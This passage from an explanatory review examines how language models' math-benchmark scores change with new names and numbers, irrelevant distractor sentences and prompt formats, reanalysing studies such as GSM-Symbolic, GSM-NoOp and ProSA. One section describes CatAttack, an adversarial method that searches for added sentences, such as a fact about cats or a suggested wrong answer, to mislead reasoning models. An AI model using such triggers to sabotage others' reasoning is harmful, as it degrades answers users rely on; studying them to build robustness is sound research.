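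Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely. They found that 98.9 percent of the equations in the tuned Gemma 2 9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K, compared with 98.3 percent on the new versions. But if a solution has four equations and errors are independent, all four would be correct 95.7 percent of the time on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on the new versions. That is a difference of about 2 points, and the model's total drop in the rerun was 3.4 points.

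### Taking the difficulty of each question into account

For their rerun, Długosz and colleagues used a method that makes better use of the link between each original question and its new versions. For each language model, they fitted the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + u + bv.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The constant a reflects the model's general level of accuracy, and b measures the effect of being a new version. The random effect u is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 templates, which allows some questions to be harder than others for that model. The analysis can then compare the Valeria version with the original toy problem instead of with an unrelated question that may be much easier. It also avoids treating 50 versions of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

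Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the median drop was 5.8 points, almost the same as in 2024. The drop was significant for eight models. After the researchers corrected for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's 20-point drop remained significant.

The other models' scores may also have dropped. If scores on a set of 100 questions vary by about 3 points, a true drop of 6 points will reach significance only about half the time. Eight significant results out of 20 is therefore close to what one would expect if most of the models had lost about 6 points.

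### How much of the drop comes from larger numbers?

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new versions as a whole contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure the effect, they summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. This sum is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the Valeria version. For the early tuned Mistral 7B, each one-unit increase in the sum multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.77, so the increase between these two versions alone would cut the odds by roughly 44 percent.

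That model did fail the Valeria version. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from 158 and got −80. It replied that the problem must contain an error. The first mistake is an arithmetic slip, but the second is subtracting in the wrong order.

Of the eight models with significant drops, four did significantly worse on questions with larger numbers. After the researchers adjusted for number size, the drop remained significant for four of the eight. For the other four, it became smaller or less certain but did not necessarily disappear. Gemma 2B's odds of answering a new version correctly were 0.42 times its odds on the original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it.

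The researchers also rewrote the eight solved examples in four other formats. Two used reworded explanations. The other two used Python code, so the model only had to write the steps and a computer did the arithmetic. One format of each kind had separate parts for the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the original questions to the new versions for the same eight models.

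| Format of the solved examples | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | −9.2 |
| Reworded | −4.0 |
| Reworded, in three parts | −3.2 |
| Python | +0.4 |
| Python, in three parts | −1.3 |

Some of this improvement would probably have happened with any new format, because the researchers selected these models for their large drops with the original one. The selection doesn't explain why the drops were smaller with Python than with the reworded examples. This difference suggests that arithmetic was a substantial part of the problem, at least for some models. Phi-2, the clearest case, lost 8 to 20 points with the three natural-language formats but had no significant drop with Python.

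For other models, Długosz and colleagues suggest different causes, which they describe as hypotheses:

- Gemma 2B may have had trouble with variable binding, which means keeping track of which value belongs to which object. Its drop vanished when the examples listed the quantities first. But its score on the original questions was only 12 percent with that format, compared with 21 percent with the simpler rewording. Its score on the new versions rose by less than 4 points, so most of the gap closed because the model did worse on the originals.
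- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, may have relied on familiar wording, since their drops were significant only with the original format. The evidence is weak for Gemma 2 9B, which still lost 5.5 points with the reworded examples.
- Llama 3 8B may have struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem. With reworded examples, its score on the original questions fell from 55 to 21 percent, and it often gave no answer at all. That is a response to layout rather than to names or numbers.

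All 20 models in the rerun date from 2024 or earlier. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tests somewhat newer models on GSM8K questions changed in meaning as well as in names and numbers. Scores fell by 1.1 percent for Grok 3, which was not significant, by about 1.4 percent for two Llama 4 models and by 2.8 percent for GPT-4.1. As the filters on the new questions became stricter, the drops grew to between 12 and 14 percent. Because the meaning changed too, these results can't isolate the effect of new names or numbers.

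### Training a model to set the numbers aside

If new numbers cause errors, one remedy is to plan the solution without them. Gao and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, trained models to do this with a method called AbstRaL. In the toy problem it would work as follows:

1. Another language model replaces the numbers with symbols, so that the blocks, animals, rings and total become in0, in1, in2 and in3.
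2. The trained model explains the solution using only symbols: out0 = in0 + in1 + in2, then out1 = in3 − out0.
3. A program extracts these equations from the explanation.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

After the first step, two questions that differ only in their numbers should be nearly identical, so much of the method's resistance to new numbers comes from its design.

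The training data consisted of 6,386 GSM8K solutions rewritten with symbols. The models first learned to imitate these solutions, then practised with rewards (reinforcement learning). A correct final answer earned 2.5 points. The model's equations earned up to 1.5 more, depending on how few symbols would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to match the expected ones, so a nearly correct plan received some credit.

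The table compares AbstRaL with ordinary prompting, in which the prompt includes eight solved examples. The last three columns come from GSM-Plus, a benchmark that alters every question in GSM8K's test set.

| Model and method | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Full test set | Full set, new numbers | Full set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ordinary | 38.0 | 34.0 | 42.4 | 34.8 | 43.6 |
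| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AbstRaL | 44.0 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, ordinary | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 84.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 |

AbstRaL almost eliminated the drop in scores caused by new numbers and reduced the drop caused by irrelevant details. The smaller model improved on every test. The larger model improved on new numbers but did slightly worse on the original questions. It did not improve on reworded questions, where its score had dropped little to begin with.

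Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary prompting may score higher on the original problems partly because the model had seen them in training. But AbstRaL also seems to introduce some errors. The larger model solved 35 test questions with ordinary prompting that it failed with AbstRaL, and Gao and colleagues attribute all 35 failures to minor misunderstandings. In one, the model read "go up to" as "go up by".

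The larger model solved 90.0 percent of the questions with new names and numbers even when it had to carry out every step itself, including the arithmetic. Without reinforcement learning, it solved 78.5 percent. The equation solver is therefore not the main reason for the gains, and separating the plan from the calculation seems to have helped this model even without the solver.

The training also raised scores on some other tasks, though unevenly. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the larger model's score rose from 43.7 to 54.8 percent. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, it rose from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, a gain of one problem.

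## Can an irrelevant detail lead a model to the wrong answer?

An irrelevant detail can lead a model to the wrong answer, especially if it seems to affect the calculation. In a 2024 test, adding one such detail to each problem lowered the scores of 23 out of 25 models by 15 to 63 percentage points. A 2026 retest, which included one of the same models, found almost no drop on problems where the added detail was clearly irrelevant. Unrelated remarks, such as a fact about cats, seem to cause few wrong answers in reasoning models, although they may make some answers longer.

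### One extra sentence in a school problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, created an early test of distractors called GSM-IC. They took 100 GSM8K problems and inserted one extra sentence before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age. According to the extra sentence, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago. (That would make him 14 when Claire was born, but the answer is still 18 + 6 = 24.)

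The researchers varied the topic of the sentence, the person it mentions and the size of its number. The table shows the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, which was given one solved example and wrote out its own steps.

| Feature | Closer to the problem | Accuracy | Further from the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same topic | 63.1 | Another topic, such as shoe size | 80.7 |
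| Person | Relative or neighbour of a character | 68.3 | Someone new | 76.6 |
| Number | Within a factor of 10 of a number in the problem | 70.2 | Much larger or smaller | 74.6 |

Codex solved 95.0 percent of the problems without an irrelevant sentence and 72.4 percent with one. Part of this drop may come from the researchers keeping only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which favors problems the model happened to get right the first time. Almost any change to the text would then lower the score somewhat. This selection can't explain why irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered the score by 18 points more than sentences on another topic.

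Even the sentences on the same topic were irrelevant to the question. In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, one sentence gives the distance a neighbour rides to the bus station every day. No sensible reader would take this as information about tickets, so the errors look like brittleness.

Some errors did not involve the irrelevant number. In another problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so a year's supply costs 8 × 12/2 = $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, Codex left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96. With another, it used the neighbour's 10 months for the soap and answered $960.

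Shi and colleagues also counted how many problems the model solved with every distractor they tried. Without repeated attempts, the share was at most 18 percent for any prompting method. It was this low partly because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that solved each version with probability 0.95, independently, would solve all 40 only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 percent of the time.

### Five small kiwis

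GSM-NoOp, part of the GSM-Symbolic study, uses distractors that are much harder to dismiss. It is named after the "no-op" in programming, an instruction that does nothing. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has.

The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table compares some of the models' results on the whole test with their results on GSM-Symbolic questions that have no distractor.

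| Model | Without distractor | With distractor | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. The "up to 65%" that Mirzadeh and colleagues report is the number of percentage points by which Phi-3-mini's score fell from 83.7 percent on the original GSM8K test set. That fall includes the small effect of new names and numbers.

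Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models often treated any mention of a discount as an instruction to multiply. The researchers suspect that similar remarks in the training data did require subtraction.

### Why would anyone mention the small kiwis?

A different explanation starts from how people communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. One of the maxims he said cooperative speakers follow, the maxim of relation, is "be relevant". In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because otherwise the remark would be pointless.

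A reader who applies the same maxim to the kiwi problem will wonder why the author mentioned the small kiwis. Perhaps Oliver threw them away, or perhaps only full-sized kiwis count. The word "but" strengthens the impression that size matters, since it usually introduces a qualification. The setting strengthens it too, because most benchmark problems, like most exam problems, contain only information the solver needs, as Shi and colleagues note.

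The answer 185 is still wrong, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has and nothing in the text says that he lost any. A careful solver who suspected that the detail about size had a purpose could answer 190 and add that five of them are small. In its printed solution, o1-mini wrote that the small kiwis had to be subtracted, without giving a reason.

Some of the mistakes in the other published examples are easier to excuse than others. In one example, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 63 − 24 = $39. Many people might do the same, because the donation appears as a condition in the question itself.

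In another example, Liam buys school supplies that total $291 at current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now if prices were 10 percent lower last year. o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90, which is what the supplies would have cost last year. Assuming that the remark about last year must matter doesn't explain this answer, because a reader who therefore mistook the listed prices for last year's would have raised them.

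One experiment also counts against the charitable explanation that models look for a purpose in every remark, at least for two small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a remark that the solution did not use. These examples should have shown the models that some remarks have no purpose, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

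### A retest with newer models

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders can't check how many of them have a second reasonable interpretation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate the test in March 2026. It had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable questions.
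2. GPT-5.5 labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. Only 117 of the 945 counted as truly irrelevant.
3. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions.

On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant distractors, they fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. That is enough questions to detect a drop of 30 points, but too few to reliably detect one of 3 or 4.

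The retest's results suggest that the models had almost no drop on the filtered questions because of the choice of questions rather than two years of progress. GPT-4o was in the original study, and the retest used the version that was current then. It too had almost no drop on the filtered questions. On the unfiltered questions, the newer models still gave answers that differed from the expected ones. The post's author instead concludes that Apple's findings no longer describe the best models.

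Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. In one excluded distractor, three of a basketball player's shots turn out to have been worth 2 points, not 3. The question seems to call for correcting the total, so the stored answer is probably wrong. If Apple's questions had similar flaws, the original drops in accuracy overstate the number of real mistakes.

Other exclusions are more debatable. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that an item had a different price last month, but accepted one about a worker's unpaid leave in an earlier month. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the distractors, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent. Their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The drops were close to zero with either auditor's selection, which makes the main result more convincing.

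In the retest, these models go wrong mainly on distractors that another model flagged as ambiguous. People may not find the same distractors ambiguous, since the other model might have flagged them because it is prone to the same misreading as the models in the test. Giving the excluded questions to people would help to settle this.

### Distractors that fit the story but have only one reading

A distractor can fit the story well without making the problem ambiguous. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write such distractors in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and he eats them all. The added distractor is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. Albert has no medium pizza, so he still eats 32 + 16 = 48 slices.

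The researchers told GPT-3.5 to avoid words such as "but" and "however", and to avoid new characters or background stories. On the resulting problems, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B fell from 62.0 to 40.2 percent, compared with drops of about 6 points on two older collections. However, this result comes from a single small model from 2023. GPT-3.5 also checked the problems, so some of the added details may have changed the correct answer.

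Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controlled the number of distractors more precisely. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts from a network of quantities in which each one is either a given number or depends on others. A program picks a chain of quantities that leads to the answer, adds others that the answer does not depend on, and turns everything into sentences. A short problem might look like this:

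> Park A has 3 cafés. Park B has one more café than Park A. Park C has twice as many cafés as Park B. How many cafés does Park B have?

The fact about Park C is the distractor. It has the same form as the other facts, but the question names the quantity to find, so a reader can work backwards from that quantity to see which facts matter. The maxim of relation gives no reason to change the answer.

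The researchers tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors. On problems with five-step solutions, the share with every step correct fell as the number of distractors grew, from 43 to 19 percent for Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 percent for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy also declined but remained relatively high. The low starting scores may partly reflect the strict scoring of steps and the benchmark's use of arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that 4 × 4 = 1. More distractors also make the text longer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of irrelevance from that of length.

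Yang and colleagues estimate that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, m:

E(m) ∝ m^δ.

For Grok-3-Beta, they give δ ≈ 0.11 for two-step problems and δ ≈ 0.49 for five-step problems, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer solutions. The second value is hard to reconcile with the step scores above. Errors rise from 57 to 81 percent as m goes from 1 to 15, which gives δ = ln(81/57)/ln 15 ≈ 0.13. With δ = 0.49, the error rate would grow almost fourfold, to well over 100 percent.

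### A fact about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models on any problem. Their method, CatAttack, had GPT-4o add text to a problem, sent the result to DeepSeek V3 and tried again, up to 20 times, until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those altered problems also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. However, a check by hand found that only 60 percent of the successful alterations had kept the problem's original meaning.

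From these the researchers chose three general sentences and added them to 225 new problems. The table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the usual rate. This assumes that the published figures are in the same order as the researchers' list of sentences. The distilled model is a smaller model trained on R1's output.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
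| Advice to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's summary, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these figures it had no effect on R1 and only a small effect on the distilled model.

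The threefold increase is also less impressive than it seems. R1's usual error rate was 1.5 percent, and it failed 4.5 percent of the problems with at least one of the three sentences. But three attempts give a model three chances to fail. If 1.5 percent is the error rate for a single attempt and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4 percent,

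even if the added sentences do nothing. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives about 8.2 percent, and the observed figure was 8.0. Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the true chance level is probably lower, and the sentences may have had some effect. The separate results for each sentence avoid this problem, but they rest on very few errors, since 1.5 percent of 225 problems is only about three.

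Of the three sentences, the advice about saving can look relevant when a problem is about money. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and pays back the opening cost in 10 months. She needs a profit of $2,500 a month, so the correct monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice added, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625. That would be correct if Kim saved 20 percent of her profit and used only the rest to pay back the cost, because 2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625.

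The question about 175 is a suggestion from the person who set the problem. On a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 made an error, reached a contradiction, cited the problem's suggestion of around 175, and gave 175. It treated the suggestion as evidence, much as Grice would predict, and was wrong as a result. This explanation doesn't apply to the cat sentence. When a model gets a coin-tossing problem wrong after that sentence is added, the cause is either brittleness or chance.

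### Longer answers

Distractors can make a model generate unnecessary tokens even if its answer is right. In the geometry problem, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. Rajeev and colleagues counted how often an added sentence made the response much longer than it was for the original problem.

| Model | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice | More than 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
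| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Distilled model | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Longer responses cost users more and take more time. However, a reasoning model's responses to the same problem can vary widely in length. The researchers do not report how often a second response to the unchanged problem was 1.5 times as long as the first, so it is unclear how much of the extra length the added sentences caused.

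### How to make a model ignore a distractor

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it can ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues tried this with Codex on GSM-IC, along with a solved example that contained a distractor. They also tried a majority vote, taking the most common answer from 20 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Problems solved with every distractor |
|---|---|---|
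| No remedy | 72.4 | 6 |
| Solved example with a distractor | 76.8 | 14 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8 | 15 |
| Instruction and example | 78.1 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 88.1 | 30 |

The instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The vote did much better. At least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7 percent of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly all of them despite the distractor, but not reliably. The instruction and the example hardly changed accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems.

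Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, found no consistent benefit from such an instruction with another model, Llama 2 70B. They suspected that a model can't fully disregard text that is still in front of it, because the mechanism that relates tokens to each other gives some weight to almost all of them. Their remedy has two steps:

1. The model rewrites the problem, keeping only the parts that are related to the question.
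2. The model solves the rewritten problem without seeing the original.

In one GSM-IC problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2 included the 1,000 books in its equation and concluded that Mary had 328 pieces. When it rewrote the problem before solving it, it left out Max and correctly answered 3 × 5 + 10 = 25.

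Rewriting the problem raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent when the distractors were on the same topic as the problem, and by about 12 points when they were chosen at random. Removing the original text seems to matter. In a related test with factual questions that included the user's opinion, accuracy was 80.3 percent when the model saw only the rewritten question and 74.5 percent when it saw both versions.

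The method takes extra computation, and the model may delete information needed for the solution. The model still has to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. That is easy for the fairground tickets, but a model that treats small size as a reason not to count a kiwi would probably keep the small kiwis in the rewritten problem and then subtract them.

Training can also help. Yang and colleagues, who built GSM-DC, trained copies of a small Llama model on 30,000 problems each. On problems with distractors and up to 15 steps, a copy trained without distractors got every step right 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for a copy trained with many distractors. The second copy did just as well as the first on problems without distractors. The benefit was much smaller for solutions of 16 to 22 steps, which were longer than any in the training data. On those, the first copy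 scored 13.2 percent and the second 18.6 percent.

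## How much do the wording of the instruction and the layout of the text matter?

Rewording a mathematics problem or changing its layout lowered accuracy by at most 3 or 4 percentage points for the strongest models tested in 2025 and 2026. Some small models lost more than 10 points. Earlier work on prompt formatting reported effects of up to 76 points on multiple-choice and classification tasks. Researchers later traced much of this kind of variation to scoring methods that miss correct answers.

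### From prompt formats to sensitivity indices

A prompt is the whole text that a model receives, including the problem, the instruction, any solved examples, and labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:". *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering style of such labels across 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B. Two later papers proposed indices for this sensitivity. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the probability of a response changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the original. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a new prompt turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

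The ProSA index is the easier one to compute. The researchers put each question to a model with 12 prompts. Some were plain, while others gave the model a role to play, made an emotional appeal or specified the form of the output. If the model answers correctly with k of n prompts, the score for that question is the share of pairs of prompts that lead to different verdicts:

S = k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)/2).

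Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. A model that is right with 11 prompts and wrong with one scores 11/66 ≈ 0.17, and a model that is right with nine and wrong with three scores 27/66 ≈ 0.41. The maximum is 36/66 ≈ 0.55, which a model scores when it is right with six prompts and wrong with six. The index for a benchmark is the average over its questions. Zhuo and colleagues consider a model robust if the value is below 0.1.

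The index compares verdicts question by question, so it detects changes that cancel out in the total score. But a model that always fails has a perfect index of 0, so a lower index does not mean a better model. On a set of programming problems, Llama 3 8B had an index of 0.10 and solved 55 percent, while GPT-4o had an index of 0.15 and solved 80 percent.

POSIX measures how much the surprisal per token of a model's response to one prompt changes when the same response follows another prompt, averaged over all pairs of prompts, so it can be above zero even if every response is identical. It does not use the correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B scored 1.12 for changes of template, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling mistakes. On open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that a single solved example in the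 prompt could make a model much less sensitive. They did not use a dedicated mathematics benchmark.

Sclar and colleagues found little sign that different models tend to do better with the same formats, as they should if some formats were simply clearer than others. When one format beat another with one model, it also did so with a second model only 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

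### How a correct answer gets marked wrong

Suppose the stored answer to a problem is 1/2. With one prompt, a model ends its solution with "1/2" in a box, as many mathematics benchmarks require. With another, it writes "so the probability is 0.5". Both answers are correct, but a program that compares the characters in the box with the stored answer accepts only the first. If the wording of the prompt affects how often the model uses a box, accuracy will seem to depend on the wording even though the mathematics is equally good.

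Scoring by shared words causes similar trouble. If the stored answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the answer gets half credit.

Many multiple-choice tests use likelihood scoring instead. The program compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, such as A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without reading a written answer. This can go wrong if the prompt asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B". The likely next token is then "I", and the small probabilities left for the four letters may be a poor guide to which answer the model would have given.

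In one task from the 2023 results, the model had to classify the stereotype in a short passage. Under likelihood scoring, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent. When a program instead compared the start of the written answer with the stored answer, accuracy was 61 percent with the colons and 33 percent without them. If the same model produced both pairs of figures, changing the scoring method reversed which format did better.

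The median gap between formats was also larger when the program compared written answers, at 12 to 28 points depending on the model. In many of the failures, the model named none of the permitted options. Sclar and colleagues found that a model's accuracy with a format was closely related to how often it gave any valid answer. Failing to answer in the required form is different from not knowing the answer.

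### Is the sensitivity a flaw or an artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the variation comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which differed in the instruction, the labels or the requested form of the answer. They scored the answers in the usual way and also had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the reference answer.

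On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent under likelihood scoring. With four options, 25 percent is what guessing would achieve, so with the worst template the method apparently measured nothing. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and may be a slip for 1.7.)

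The table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical rankings). The last column comes from a check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Ranking agreement, usual scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Same verdict with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
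| OpenbookQA | Multiple choice | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Written | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | Written | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Written | – | 0.81 | 88% |

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, these figures cover only the four open models, because the researchers could not use likelihood scoring on the others. Hua and colleagues report agreement of 0.90 on GPQA Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes the three company models. Among the four open models, the ranking still depended quite strongly on the template.

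The retest also included two older models, one of which was the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge scored the answers, and its average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent. Scoring therefore probably inflated some of the variation reported for the Llama 2 family in 2023 too, although the retest used different tasks and a version with more training.

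On the multiple-choice benchmarks, using a judge instead of likelihood scoring changed both how the models answered and how their answers were marked. Likelihood scoring forces an immediate choice between the options, whereas the judge marks a written answer, which can include some reasoning. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of fairer marking from the benefit of letting the model write. Either way, the large swings depended on the test method and were not a fixed property of the models.

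Only one of the six benchmarks, MATH, tests mathematics, using high-school competition problems with short answers. Its total scores were already stable across templates under the usual scoring, because the scoring program accepts equivalent answers such as 0.5 and 1/2. The study therefore gives no example of better scoring removing a large effect in mathematics. The MATH templates also varied little in wording, with labels such as "Problem:" or "Solve the following math problem:", though the solved examples changed from one template to the next.

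Individual answers were less stable than the totals. GPT-4.1-mini got the same verdict with all 12 templates on 34 of the 50 MATH questions. On the other 16, it was right with some templates and wrong with others. The published agreement statistic, Fleiss' κ, makes it possible to estimate the ProSA index for these answers. For right-or-wrong verdicts,

κ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the overall accuracy and D is the average share of pairs of templates with different verdicts, which is exactly the ProSA index. For MATH, κ was 0.79. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, D is at most 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11. The 16 questions with mixed verdicts put it at 0.05 or more. So GPT-4.1-mini was somewhere near the 0.1 threshold for robustness, even though its total score hardly moved.

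Hua and colleagues describe the effect of templates on correctness as minimal, which is fair for benchmark scores. A different prompt may still change the answer to a single hard question, although almost any edit to the text can do this when two possible next tokens are nearly equally likely.

### Complete rewordings of competition problems

*MathRobust-LV* rewords the problem itself instead of the template around it, much as a teacher might when writing a second version of an exam. It starts from 130 high-school problems, half from MATH and half from an archive of past competitions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two new versions of every problem, and the researchers checked all 520 by hand. Each version has new wording, a new setting and a new variable name but is meant to keep the numbers, the reasoning and the answer. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 34 models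 tested.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | −3.3 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron 1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |

Twenty-eight of the 34 models did worse on the reworded problems, and the median drop was about 2 points. GPT-5's drop was equivalent to one problem out of 130. The researchers give no error bars, and a drop of 2 or 3 points could be chance for most individual models.

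One published error involves a lottery problem. A professor picks six numbers between 1 and 46 whose base-10 logarithms add up to a whole number, and the task is to find the probability that the professor holds the winning ticket. The small model Qwen3 4B correctly answered 1/4 on the original version. On a new version with a different professor and "whole number" instead of "integer", it found the same eleven usable numbers but miscounted the possible tickets and answered 1/2. It made this mistake after interpreting the problem correctly, so the new wording may not have caused the error.

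The benchmark's main example has a different problem. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs, Nate walks 12, and their pay depends on the number of dogs. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4x new dogs or x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

so x = 5, since x is not zero. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. Bob gives y signed copies to Alice, and the question concerns the ratio of Alice's first editions to Bob's signed copies. But signed copies do not add to the number of first editions. Read literally, the text gives (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), so y = 8, while the stored answer is still 5.

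This slip matters because the researchers chose their method of rewriting after a trial on this problem alone. GPT-4o and o1-mini each solved the original in all five attempts, but GPT-4o solved the book version only once and o1-mini never did. The researchers took such results as a sign that complete rewording was the hardest kind of change, but the models may have been solving the new problem as written.

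Similar slips are probably rare in the full benchmark. GPT-5 gave the stored answer to 504 of the 520 new versions, so at most 16 can have a wrong stored answer, unless GPT-5 sometimes guessed what the author meant. Even a few wrong stored answers would lower most models' scores together and could account for part of a 2-point drop.

### Paraphrases, typing errors and layout in school problems

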